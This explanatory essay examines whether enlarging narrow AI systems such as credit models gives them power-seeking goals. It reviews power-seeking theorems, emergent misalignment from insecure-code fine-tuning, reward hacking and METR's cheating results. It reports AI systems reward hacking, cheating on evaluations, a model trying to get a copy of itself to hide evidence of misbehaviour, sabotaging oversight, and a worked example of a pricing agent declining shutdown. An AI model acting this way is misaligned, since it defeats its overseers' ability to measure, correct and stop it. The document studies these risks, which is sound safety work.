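*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a mathematical form. Suppose an agent can switch off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Nobody knows its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest reward, so switching off is optimal one time in four and staying on three times in four. If staying on gave access to 999 outcomes, switching off would be optimal only one time in 1,000.

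The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the three outcomes where it stays on, so switching off is optimal. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes. Being off gets the 10 in only 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

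The power of a state can be defined, roughly, as the average, over many possible goals, of the best reward an agent could go on to get from there. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is 0.5 when the agent is switched off, because only one outcome is left. It rises to 0.75 when the agent can still pick the best of three outcomes.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, replacing its usual score with arbitrary rewards for the situations a player can end up in. In one position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most have nothing to do with eating dots.

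### What the theorem assumes

The agent must follow an optimal policy, meaning that it always does what earns the most reward. It must also be patient, because the off-switch result is about long-run average reward. An agent that counted only the next step would compare being off with the single state that follows staying on. With independent rewards, its chance of staying on would be one half.

The environment must contain an off switch, a state that the agent can enter but never leave. The options must also be symmetric, in the sense that swapping the rewards of two outcomes turns a goal that favours switching off into one that favours staying on.

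Counting reward functions also doesn't measure how likely developers are to build an agent with one of them. In the example above, only a quarter of the arrangements make switching off optimal, but a designer who wants the agent to switch off can choose one of those. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

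Their proof is about one agent keeping its own options open. They conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A credit-scoring model meets almost none of these conditions, however many parameters it has. A larger model may come close to the lowest possible loss, but the loss measures the quality of its probabilities, not of the states of the world that follow from them. The model has no sequence of actions to plan. Its inputs describe a borrower and its output is a number, so it has no shutdown state to enter or avoid. The symmetry is also missing, because log loss has a single best answer for each group of borrowers, which is their true default rate.

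A lender is likely to replace a model that predicts badly, so the model's scores could still affect whether the lender keeps using it. But ordinary training on past borrowers doesn't reward a model for being kept at the next review, for the same reason that it didn't reward the model for preventing defaults.

The theorem's reasoning does apply to the Go engine within the game. A player with more useful moves available can usually pursue more plans, so a strong engine will often keep its options open on the board, and a bigger engine should get better at this. However, nothing in the game represents the computer's off switch, so this skill does not include keeping the computer switched on.

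A pricing agent that could decline a shutdown request would meet more of the conditions. Suppose it earns 10 a day while it is on and nothing once it is off, and its daily discount factor is 0.99. Staying on is then worth 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000, so an agent that planned well enough would decline the request. It would do so because it has the option to decline and a long horizon, and a small network could learn this as well as a large one.

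### From random goals to trained ones

Training does not pick goals at random, and Turner himself later argued that trained policies need not pursue reward at all. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the theorem to agents with goals shaped by training.

Krakovna and Kramar start from the set of all goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Training limits the rewards these goals can assign to states the agent has visited, but not to states it hasn't. They assume that the agent ends up with a goal drawn at random from this set.

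Now the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If its goal makes shutting down optimal, the shutdown state must have a high reward. We can swap that reward with the reward of a new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The swapped goal fits the training data just as well, because only the rewards of unvisited states have changed, but it favours staying on. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then favour staying on, which is three-quarters for n = 3 and 99% for n = 99.

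How many states count depends on how heavily the agent discounts future reward. In this version, the shutdown state gives reward only once, while a state the agent can stay in gives reward on every step. If the agent needs t steps to reach such a state, its discounted number of visits is γ^(t−1)/(1 − γ), which must be more than 1 for the state to count. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, only states one step away count, while with 0.9, states up to 22 steps away do.

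Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions, and some of them are strong. They assume that all rewards are zero or positive, because an agent that lost 0.1 on every step and had nothing left to gain would do best to shut down at once. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The random draw is the hardest assumption to accept. A network uses the same parameters in new situations as in old ones, so its behaviour in new situations is usually related to what it learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, did not adopt an arbitrary new target when the coin moved. The figure of n/(n + 1) is therefore a reason to test how an agent responds to shutdown, but a poor estimate of how often it will resist. The figure does not apply to a credit model, which has no goal in the required sense.

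### Useful does not mean pursued

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence is for the first.

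Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals.

Thorstad also argues that misalignment alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The known cases of agents learning the wrong goal are much less extreme than a catastrophe would require, and many involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, a general language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from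 what it does when it can act.

The bank example is also less reassuring for a narrow agent than for a general one. Thorstad has other values that hold him back, but a pricing agent that pursued only profit would have none. If it could rob a bank, nothing in its objective would count against doing so. Present pricing programs are safe in this respect because they can only set prices and have no information about banks. A developer who gives such an agent wider powers removes part of that protection without adding any values that would restrain it.

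*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, also questions the first claim. Using decision theory, he finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would favour some kinds of choices, including ones that leave less to chance or preserve their desires. A small calculation shows how the bias against chance can arise. Suppose an agent chooses between outcome A, outcome B, and a coin toss between C and D. The four outcomes have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, which is rarely very high, so it is the best choice only 29% of the time, rather than the third of the time expected if no option were favoured.

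According to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. He also warns that defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up makes power useful by definition. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the preference for keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

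### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks the critics have found a real gap in the arguments but that the basic idea contains some truth. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose ranking of final outcomes is randomly generated. Such an agent is strictly more likely to take one path than another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing, which leads to about the same result as being off, and can also do other things.

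The agent will almost certainly choose a path that gives it more options of every kind, even if that path carries a small risk. A general increase in money or computing power might come close to doing this.

Few real choices are so clear-cut, because most options close off some possibilities while opening others. The natural way to extend the idea is to say that a path offers more power if it has more options, whatever those options are. Tarsney shows that this doesn't always work. In one of his examples, going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries:

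| Path | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The first lottery on the lower path is the upper path with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the lower path also has an extra choice. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it has the opposite preference. If we know nothing about its goals, the two preferences are equally likely, so we can't predict which way it will go by counting the options on each path.

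Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of limited use for prediction, though more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. His version of the wider argument needs only a default tendency to pursue useful things, so it allows that agents do not always pursue them. Before releasing a capable agent, developers would have to be confident that training had removed this tendency. This is a reasonable worry about general agents that already plan in the world. However, everyone in the dispute starts from an agent with preferences over outcomes, so none of them gives a reason to think that enlarging a credit model would turn it into such an agent.

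### When capability makes a bad proxy worse

Scale can still make a narrow system behave worse within its task. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy, and scored them on the true reward.

Some proxies included the right things but weighted them wrongly, for instance by giving smooth acceleration too little weight compared with journey times. Others used a different quantity for the same idea, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. More capable agents could earn more proxy reward but less true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four cases Pan and colleagues found a phase transition, a sudden change in the agent's behaviour as the model grew.

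An invented case shows why the change might be sudden. Suppose a lender trains a pricing network to maximise this year's revenue. A small network can only charge every customer the same penalty fee, and it earns revenue of 100 and long-run profit of 100. A slightly larger one sets fees a little better and raises both to 103. A still larger one identifies the customers who never read their statements and charges them ten times as much. Revenue rises to 108, but long-run profit drops to 40 when those customers find out and leave. A lender that tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning, and revenue, the proxy, would have risen with each increase in size.

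This pattern is not universal, since Gao and colleagues found that over-optimisation was no worse for the larger of the two language models they compared. It probably depends on whether extra capacity makes a new exploit possible. The drop may also be harder to notice in general models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these models rarely fail at the task altogether and more often learn to look good to the evaluator without achieving what developers wanted.

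In the pricing example, all three networks have the same objective, and the largest is just better at raising revenue. Pan and colleagues' results also concern how well agents do on a fixed proxy, so they are evidence of more effective reward hacking, not wider goals.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If larger models did develop stable goals of their own, their mistakes should increasingly point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

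error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 12 half the time and 14 half the time. Its average is 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1 and its total squared error is 10. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 has no bias and a variance of 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 10% for the first model and 100% for the second.

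They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on log loss. The clearest result was that on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from inconsistency.

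Harder questions take longer, which might explain this. So Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible. The effect would then come from the questions rather than the models.

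Another of the paper's results is evidence against length as the cause. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, the inconsistent share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, as expected, but an agent can't do this with an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones made fewer errors on all groups of general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy.

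### Toy networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an optimiser, a hand-written program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The function was 50 times more curved in its steepest direction than in its flattest. They trained the networks on many pairs of a position and the optimiser's next step. The networks then had to descend from new starting points without the optimiser, taking each step from where their last one ended.

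Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a network learns the right target before or after it learns to pursue one reliably. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. On average they headed for the right place, and most of their remaining error came from inconsistent steps. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to sustain a long, coherent sequence of actions.

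However, the experiment had little chance of producing a wrong goal, because every example came from an optimiser with the correct target. A small network that missed the target was copying poorly rather than competently pursuing another goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM similarly objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to do the wrong thing. One of the researchers replied that measured trends in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a fair defence of small experiments in general, but a trend in how well networks copy the right optimiser may not predict how they would behave if training left the target ambiguous.

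### What the measure can miss

RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherent". The measure is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a larger version of the first model above answers 10 half the time and 11 half the time. Its variance falls from 1 to 0.25 and its squared bias from 9 to 0.25. The inconsistent share of its error rises from 10% to 50%, although it is a much better model by any ordinary standard. The researchers accepted in replies to RobertM's post that the word had caused confusion. One of them said they had measured only whether errors agree across repeated attempts.

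Consistent errors don't imply a goal either. The credit formula has no goal, but it gives the same applicant the same score every time, so its variance is zero and all its error counts as bias. By this measure, it looks the same as a system that pursues the wrong outcome with perfect consistency.

The parties also disagree about what the size results show. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent as models grew, or their consistency did not change. A researcher replied that two of the three main comparisons showed the opposite: the toy networks, and a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, people, organisations and AI systems to be less coherent. The survey is evidence about opinions more than about AI. The fairest reading is the team's revised summary, which describes the relationship between intelligence and inconsistency as "inconsistent".

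Repeated tests with known right answers could also miss a hidden goal. RobertM objected that *The Hot Mess of AI* leaves out models that deceive their developers. The researcher answered that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This bias would appear only if the tests included a situation where the model acted on its goal, and multiple-choice science questions probably don't. The paper is therefore good evidence that the 2025 models it tested often failed erratically on long tasks, but only weak evidence about whether later models could have stable goals.

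Hägele and colleagues add that bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective or because the objective departs from what people wanted. They say their own tasks had little of the second kind, but they worry that where the objective is poor, this kind would become the main source of error as models improve and other errors shrink. Making a credit model larger would likewise not fix the flaws in its 90-day label.

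## What changes when a narrow objective is applied to a general model?

Developers train a large language model to predict the next word of a text, a fixed objective about as simple as a credit model's. The model is still general because its training text covers almost everything people write about. When developers later fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), a narrow objective can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects.

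### One loss, many skills

*Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) gives the standard formula for the loss. It is the average, over every word in the training text, of

−log p(next word | all the words before it).

This is the log loss from the credit example, with thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. (In practice the outcomes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

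Suppose a language model has to predict what follows "17 boxes at £6 each, so the total was £". A model that has learned only that a number comes next might spread its probability evenly over 100 plausible totals, for a loss of 4.6, while one that can multiply might give 102 a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. Elsewhere in the training text, learning French and the language it is translated into helps the model predict translations, and learning the rules of chess helps it predict the moves in a recorded game. Each skill lowers the average loss a little. Multiplication and French don't help predict anything in a table of past borrowers, so a credit model trained on that table with the same kind of loss learns neither.

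In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, Weber and Bruni (2021) tracked how models learn words such as "any" and "ever", which appear mostly in negative sentences and questions. They found that separate tasks arise naturally within the single objective of language modelling.

Language models passed people at next-token prediction early. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in two experiments that people did consistently worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large. At the time, most researchers considered language models worse than people at answering questions and writing code. A low loss on text therefore doesn't guarantee any particular skill. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes this point about planning, and describes cases where a model trained on many examples of a task still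 fails at new examples of it. Some tasks that are too hard to learn this way become learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps.

### Rewards for finished work

After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. Many then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing code that must pass a set of tests. The reward might be 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, which is as narrow as the reward in Go.

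A general model may have more ways to earn reward than a narrow system does. A Go engine has no move that changes how the winner is decided. A language model working as an agent may be able to run commands and edit files, and it has learned a lot about software from pre-training, including how tests work. If it is rewarded for passing tests, it might write good code, write code that handles only the cases being tested, or change the tests.

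*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied such behaviour in simple grid worlds designed in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning. It reports that further reinforcement learning did not correct the failures, and concludes that reward hacking is a structural result of capable models optimising proxies. Results from grid worlds can't establish this for every setting, but the conclusion fits the earlier proof that almost every practical proxy is hackable.

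### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the fine-tuning data (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

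The best-known estimate of how often the model misbehaved is 20%, the share of its answers to eight questions that were misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose those eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. The 6% rate on 48 questions fixed in advance is the better estimate.

The experiment had two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. In the training data that did cause misalignment, the user had not agreed to receive insecure code.

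*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison with secure code on four models. GPT-4o graded the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
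| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered the alignment score much more than secure code did in every case. Secure code also lowered the score for the two Qwen models, so comparing only with the original model would exaggerate the effect of insecure code.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation starts with pre-training, when a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and so has to learn to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant by default, but it can still imitate the other characters.

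An example with invented numbers shows how training on bad code might bring back malicious characters. Suppose the model initially answers as a malicious character 1% of the time. Such a character would slip a given flaw into the code 50% of the time, and the assistant would do so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, which raises its probability from 1% to 34%. A second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, the assistant would be as likely as the malicious character to write it, and the probability of the malicious character would stay at 1%. Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely, although it doesn't carry out this calculation.

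In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. The feature they named the "toxic persona" was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it caused the original GPT-4o to give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

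The same team also produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. The team also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The rewards gave the model no examples of how a villain talks, so it probably already had a representation of such behaviour, which the rewards strengthened.

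Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning does more than shift a model towards a darker character. They asked each model to play 100 people and rate moral questions from 0 to 5. The share of answers at either extreme rose from 19% for the original GPT-4o to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent. They suggest that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to keep characters distinct, while its general knowledge held up. Part of the damage also appeared after training on the harmless, secure code.

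### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, with different random seeds, then asked it to complete 240 sentences. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, and three others showed it in one.

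The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Most of this correlation comes from the few models with more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link with size in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. The two results are compatible for insecure code, because the largest of those eight models had only 70 billion parameters, and none gave a misaligned answer to the usual eight questions after training on insecure code.

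For harmful advice, the disagreement is harder to explain. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.90 with model size after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, which covered several kinds of bad advice and other harmful data, a model with 14 billion parameters changed the most, almost twice as much as the one with 70 billion. It also lost the most general ability, which may have inflated its score. Each study trained only one or two copies of a model on each dataset, so chance could account for some of the difference.

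Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment on insecure code, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill being taught. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. They conclude that emergent misalignment results mostly from training for too long.

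With medical advice, however, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. Reckless medical advice overlaps with the test questions about safety and harm, so some of this misalignment is the trained behaviour itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty with risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate changed during training, but found no run that learned the advice equally well and was clearly better aligned on other subjects.

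A model may not be entirely safe even when stopping its training early seems to work. Schreiber and Goldstein tried prompts designed to draw out misaligned answers. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as a copy trained on secure code, which is reassuring, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as its fully trained version.

### Longer answers and hidden differences

Several studies suggest that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues removed almost all of the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it on secure code for 35 steps. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

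*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a result can mislead. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe advice seemed to reverse the model's misalignment within 40 examples and even to protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were made similar, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. The study covers only one model in detail. Rao and colleagues argue that researchers have overestimated how robust the effect is, without denying that it exists.

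The usual measure also leaves out a good deal. Domingues and colleagues tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They measured each change as

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

If a model deceives in 50% of test cases before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, the result is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.

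Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Training on insecure code and training on one set of faulty maths answers both gave a rate of zero on the eight questions, but the first raised discrimination by 0.18 and the second raised deception by 0.31. The single rate tracked the overall amount of change quite well, so it is useful as a rough measure, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

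### Why a credit model has no counterpart

A lender that trains a credit model from scratch starts with parameters that are zero or random, so the model contains no assistant that bad data could corrupt or malicious character that it could bring back. If someone swapped the labels of several thousand borrowers, the model would learn to give good customers high risk scores and cost the lender a lot of money. But it could not recommend crimes, because it can only return a probability.

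The errors would still spread to some extent, because all borrowers' scores depend on the same parameters. A general model also shares parameters, but across thousands of different skills. *SoK* (2025), a paper on the security of AI-written code, found a spread in the opposite direction from the one Betley and colleagues reported. Fine-tuning two families of language models on text unrelated to programming made their code less secure, although it worked as well as before. Hazardous text increased the number of vulnerabilities by 34%, more than twice the increase from harmless text.

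What the model learned before narrow fine-tuning also affects where the misalignment appears. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of models as they read test questions before fine-tuning. From this alone, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards. A new credit model has no earlier training, so this kind of prediction isn't possible for it.

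A lending model is protected because it is trained from scratch, not because its subject is lending. A lender might instead fine-tune a language model to assess applications and write to customers. If the training examples contained enough bad financial advice, the model could become misaligned in conversations unrelated to loans. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when a quarter of their health examples contained subtly wrong advice, but for code, about three-quarters of the examples had to be flawed.

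### Reward hacking that spreads

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a similar effect could arise from reward hacking during the kind of reinforcement learning companies use for their products. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team then trained the model to behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some contexts.

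One remedy in that study, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed on these tasks. The reasoning is the same as for insecure code in a lesson, since a well-behaved assistant might also use a permitted shortcut. In small fine-tuning experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, this method prevented misalignment on the usual questions, but the permission then triggered misalignment, as did harmless instructions with similar wording. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning.

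Wang and colleagues found that misbehaviour spread less widely. After their model learned to cheat on real programming problems, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This could be a case where a single overall rate misses specific kinds of misbehaviour.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in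 the same set-up.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two properly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Excluding the five cheating attempts gives two out of five, or 40%, but uses only half of the data. The time horizon depends on where the success rate falls below 50%, so in this example it is longer than these tasks if cheating counts as success and shorter under the other two rules.

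METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success treats finding a hidden answer as equal to days of skilled work. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

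In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### A goal, a habit or a task without limits

Some of this misbehaviour might come from a stable goal, which would lead a model towards the same outcome in many situations and by different means. Emergent misalignment is broad enough to fit this explanation, and the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined. However, the original model gave ordinary answers most of the time, and training on insecure code made models less consistent even when playing the same character. Most of the tests also asked for a single answer to a question, so a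 model could recommend robbing a bank without taking any steps towards an outcome of its own.

The concealment METR reports in GPT-5.6 Sol is more worrying. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence would help a model pursue a long-term goal, but it would also help one trying only to finish its current task. The erratic failures in the "Hot Mess" study are only weak evidence about later models such as this one.

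A learned habit is the better explanation where misbehaviour depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and 10% was ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 1% of the answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the instructions asked for answers formatted like code. With this kind of cue, misalignment could return even after 10,000 further examples of good behaviour. A model with a stable goal would have no obvious reason to pursue it only when a user mentions a fishing trip. But habit in the ordinary sense doesn't explain everything,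 because the models did things worse than anything in their training data.

METR's results on cheating fit best with a model that pursues its task with too few limits. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in different ways on different tasks, which takes more flexibility than repeating a learned response, and each way of cheating was a means of getting a passing score. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, as we would expect if the models were working out what the task required. This explanation doesn't require a model to have a goal that outlasts the task, though the belief tests described earlier suggest that reinforcement learning can also move a model towards pursuing the grader's approval. It doesn't explain emergent misalignment, because praising Nazis doesn't help a model finish a task.

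Experiments could separate these explanations further. If the honest method were easy and cheating saved no effort, a model only pursuing the task would have little reason to cheat, while one with a habit of cheating might do it anyway. If a model kept trying to influence its scores after the task had ended, when they no longer affected the result, that would be better evidence that it had a goal of its own.

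METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more concerned if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned a good deal about being tested. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

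## Would keeping systems narrow avoid the risk?

If making a credit model bigger doesn't give it wider goals, developers might avoid unintended goals by building only narrow systems. Several researchers have proposed versions of this policy. Critics doubt customers would accept such systems, and it's unclear how capable a narrow system can be in fields such as programming.

### What narrowness removes

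In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that people could lose control of an AI system only if it has three properties: intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it), affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They think removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger. Narrow training limits intelligence, because a system that knows only about driving has little knowledge it could use to plan anything else.

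They think people might safely run even narrow agents, such as self-driving cars or robots for drug discovery, if the agents' knowledge and actions both stay within one domain. Some risk would remain, partly because several narrow agents could collude, as pricing programs might. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, add that narrow systems may lack dangerous knowledge, for example about weapons, and may be easier to understand and check.

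Bengio and colleagues don't consider an ordinary classifier trained on log loss goal-directed, but they say it does have a preference if its developers give one class double weight. Suppose a lender doubles the loss on borrowers who default. If a fraction q of a group defaults, a score of p gives an average loss of −2q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2q/(1 + q). A group with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 18%, above the earlier cut-off of 16.7%, so the lender refuses good customers. This is a preference only in a weak sense, since the model still doesn't choose its scores for their effects.

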